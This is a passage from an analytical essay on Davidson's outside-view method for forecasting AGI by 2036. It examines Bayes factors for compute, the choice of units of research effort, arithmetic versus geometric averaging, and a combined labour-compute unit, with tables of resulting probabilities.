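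| 4 | 27% | 6.9% | 12% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 48% | 7.7% | 26% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 90% | 9.3% | 78% | 14.6% |

With X = 5, even an overwhelming Bayes factor in favor of compute adds only about three points to the forecast. Someone who is impressed by scaling and wants a much higher forecast therefore has to argue for a low X or for the biological estimates.

The Bayes factor is hard to determine because Davidson's rules give only a probability of AGI and don't predict how well a chess program or a language model will perform. To calculate one, a forecaster has to add an assumption from outside the method about what each unit implies for progress short of AGI.

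The long smooth rise in capability deserves a factor close to 1, because it fits all three units. Comparisons of models that differ only in size deserve a larger factor, though they don't show that compute matters more than people do. The progress from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 lowers the overall factor. A factor between 2 and 5 seems much easier to defend than one of 100, because 100 would mean that the last decade's progress was almost inconceivable if researchers were the right unit.

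Writing the factor down also guards against double counting, because anyone can see that the forecaster has already used the success of scaling.

### The choice of units to average

Averaging protects against choosing the wrong unit from a list, but the result still depends on which units are listed. The units that come to mind first tend to be growing fast. People publish graphs of training compute and the number of AI papers because they rise steeply, and hardly anyone graphs an input that has stagnated. Every unit that has grown faster than usual raises the average, so a list of salient inputs biases the forecast towards earlier AGI.

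Adding a slower unit to the equal thirds is a simple way to test this. One candidate is the number of major conceptual advances, on the view that AGI is waiting for ideas. Suppose that a typical ambitious field produces such an advance every ten years, and that AI has managed one every twenty. These rates are invented, and deciding what counts as a major advance would be contentious. On these assumptions each calendar year is worth half an ordinary year of research, and the forecast for 2036 is

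8/(299 + 32 + 8) = 2.4%.

If each of the four units starts with a quarter of the weight, the average drops from 6.2% to 5.0%. The failures also raise the slow unit's weight from 25% to 30%.

Adding a faster-growing unit raises the average instead. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018, according to one of the sources Davidson lists. If total attendance is the fourth unit and is assumed to have grown at that rate since 1956, its forecast is 11% and the average rises to 7.1%. Attendance is a plausible enough stand-in for effort that somebody might include it. Adding one unit thus moved the average by about one percentage point in either direction, several times more than updating on 64 years of failure did.

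Davidson could fairly object that conceptual advances should be left out because they are an output of research and his isolated forecaster hears only about inputs. But that doesn't make the remaining list balanced, because restricting it to inputs may remove the slowest-moving things on which AGI depends. Putting weight on AGI being impossible is a crude correction, since it works like adding a unit in which no trials ever take place. Giving that possibility a 10% starting weight lowers the equal-thirds average from 6.2% to 5.3%.

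Spreading belief across units also requires deciding which ones count as separate. If record compute, total compute and the price of compute were each listed, equal weights would give compute three times the weight of calendar years. A forecaster can avoid this by first dividing the weight between families of units and then splitting it within each family, as Davidson did with his 30 points for compute. But the result still depends on how the forecaster defines the families. Treating researchers and compute as a single family of research inputs, for instance, would give calendar years half the weight.

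### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Every average so far has been arithmetic, a sum of the probabilities multiplied by their weights. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds when they combine several people's opinions. They convert each probability to odds, average the logarithms of the odds, and convert the result back to a probability.

The three forecasts in the equal-thirds example are so close together that their arithmetic average (6.2%) and geometric average (6.0%) are nearly the same. The two averages differ much more when the forecasts are far apart. For example, a sceptic's calendar-year forecast might be 0.5%, from a first-trial probability of 1/3000, and an enthusiast's compute forecast might be 22%, from X = 1 and $100 billion of spending. With equal weights, the arithmetic average is 11% and the geometric average is 3.7%.

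An arithmetic average depends mostly on the high forecasts. If a rule with a weight of 10% gives a 50% chance of AGI, the average can't be below 5%, however sceptical the other rules are. This is why the evolution rule contributes so much to Davidson's total. In a geometric average, a very low forecast can lower the result to a comparable degree.

If the weights represent the probability that each rule is correct, the arithmetic average is the right one to use. If there is a 30% chance that the compute rule is correct, and a 10% chance of AGI if it is, compute contributes 3 percentage points to the overall probability of AGI, whatever the other rules imply. Alex's calculation relied on the same principle.

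The geometric average also fails if we allow that AGI may be impossible. That hypothesis gives AGI a probability of zero, which makes the whole average zero however little weight the hypothesis has. Replacing the zero with a very small number doesn't help, because the forecast then depends on which number we choose, and it shouldn't. With the equal-thirds rules and a 10% starting weight on impossibility, the geometric average is 1.4% if the zero is replaced with one in a million and 0.5% if it is replaced with one in a billion.

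The case for the arithmetic average assumes that exactly one rule is correct, but Davidson says he doesn't literally believe the biological hypotheses, which get 25 of his 100 points. His weights make more sense if each one covers a range of similar views, represented by a typical rule. That is a reasonable shortcut, but it means no evidence could show that 15% was the right weight for the evolution rule.

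### Counting labour and compute together

Most people who study AI progress think that both researchers and compute contribute to it. An average over rival units instead describes someone who believes that only one of them matters and isn't sure which.

In the combined unit that Davidson suggests for future research, a trial is a 1% increase in

A = L^α × C^(1 − α),

where L is labour, C is compute, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets labour's share. (A is a combined measure of effort here, whereas in the growth equation it stood for the level of technology.) He doesn't develop the idea, and he asks how one could estimate the first-trial probability for it.

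One can get a rough answer by extending his own method. Let L be total researcher-years and C the record for compute, and suppose that the combined input of a typical ambitious field grows by 4.3% a year, the rate he used for researchers. The prior then gives even odds of AGI after A has risen by 5.47 orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, the growth of A is a weighted average of the growth of its two parts:

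orders of magnitude of A = α × (orders of L) + (1 − α) × (orders of C).

With 11% annual growth, researcher-years rose by 2.9 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020 and would rise by another 0.73 by 2036. Compute rose by 17.7, and the conservative forecast adds 3.34. If α is 5/6, A has risen by 5.37 orders and has 1.16 to come, which gives

1.16/(5.47 + 5.37 + 1.16) = 9.7%.

The joint unit's forecast is higher than the forecast for researcher-years alone (8.0%) or for compute alone with X = 5 (6.9%). An average of those two forecasts cannot exceed 8.0%, but the joint unit's forecast can, because growth in researchers and growth in compute add together.

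α is another way of expressing the exchange rate X, which is the ratio of the two exponents, α/(1 − α). For example, an X of 5 corresponds to an α of 5/6.

| α | Corresponding X | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (researchers only) | | 65% | 8.0% |
| 10/11 | 10 | 56% | 9.0% |
| 5/6 | 5 | 50% | 9.7% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 35% | 11.4% |
| 0 (compute only) | | 24% | 12.6% |

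The forecast is less sensitive to α than the compute rule was to X, which produced forecasts from 4.4% to 12.6% under the same conservative spending. The joint unit also lets the two sides of the dispute argue about a specific quantity, the value of α. A critic who thinks compute has no place in an outside view sets α to 1 and gets the researcher-year forecast. Anyone who chooses a lower value is adding a claim about AI, and the table shows how many percentage points that claim changes the forecast by.

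But the unit needs two further assumptions. One is the typical growth of the combined input in other fields. Davidson's 4.3% is only a stand-in for this, because it measures growth in the number of people, and laboratories in other sciences have also acquired better instruments and faster computers. If their combined input typically grew by 6% a year, the forecast with α at 5/6 would fall from 9.7% to 8.2%.

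The other assumption, that α has stayed the same since 1956, is hard to believe given how little computation went into developing the early programs. If only researchers counted until the end of 2020, and α has been 5/6 since then, the growth in compute before 2021 no longer counts as failed trials, while future growth counts in full. The forecast then rises to 12.2%. Letting α change in this way probably describes the history of AI more accurately, but the forecaster is choosing the date of the change after seeing what deep learning did with more compute.
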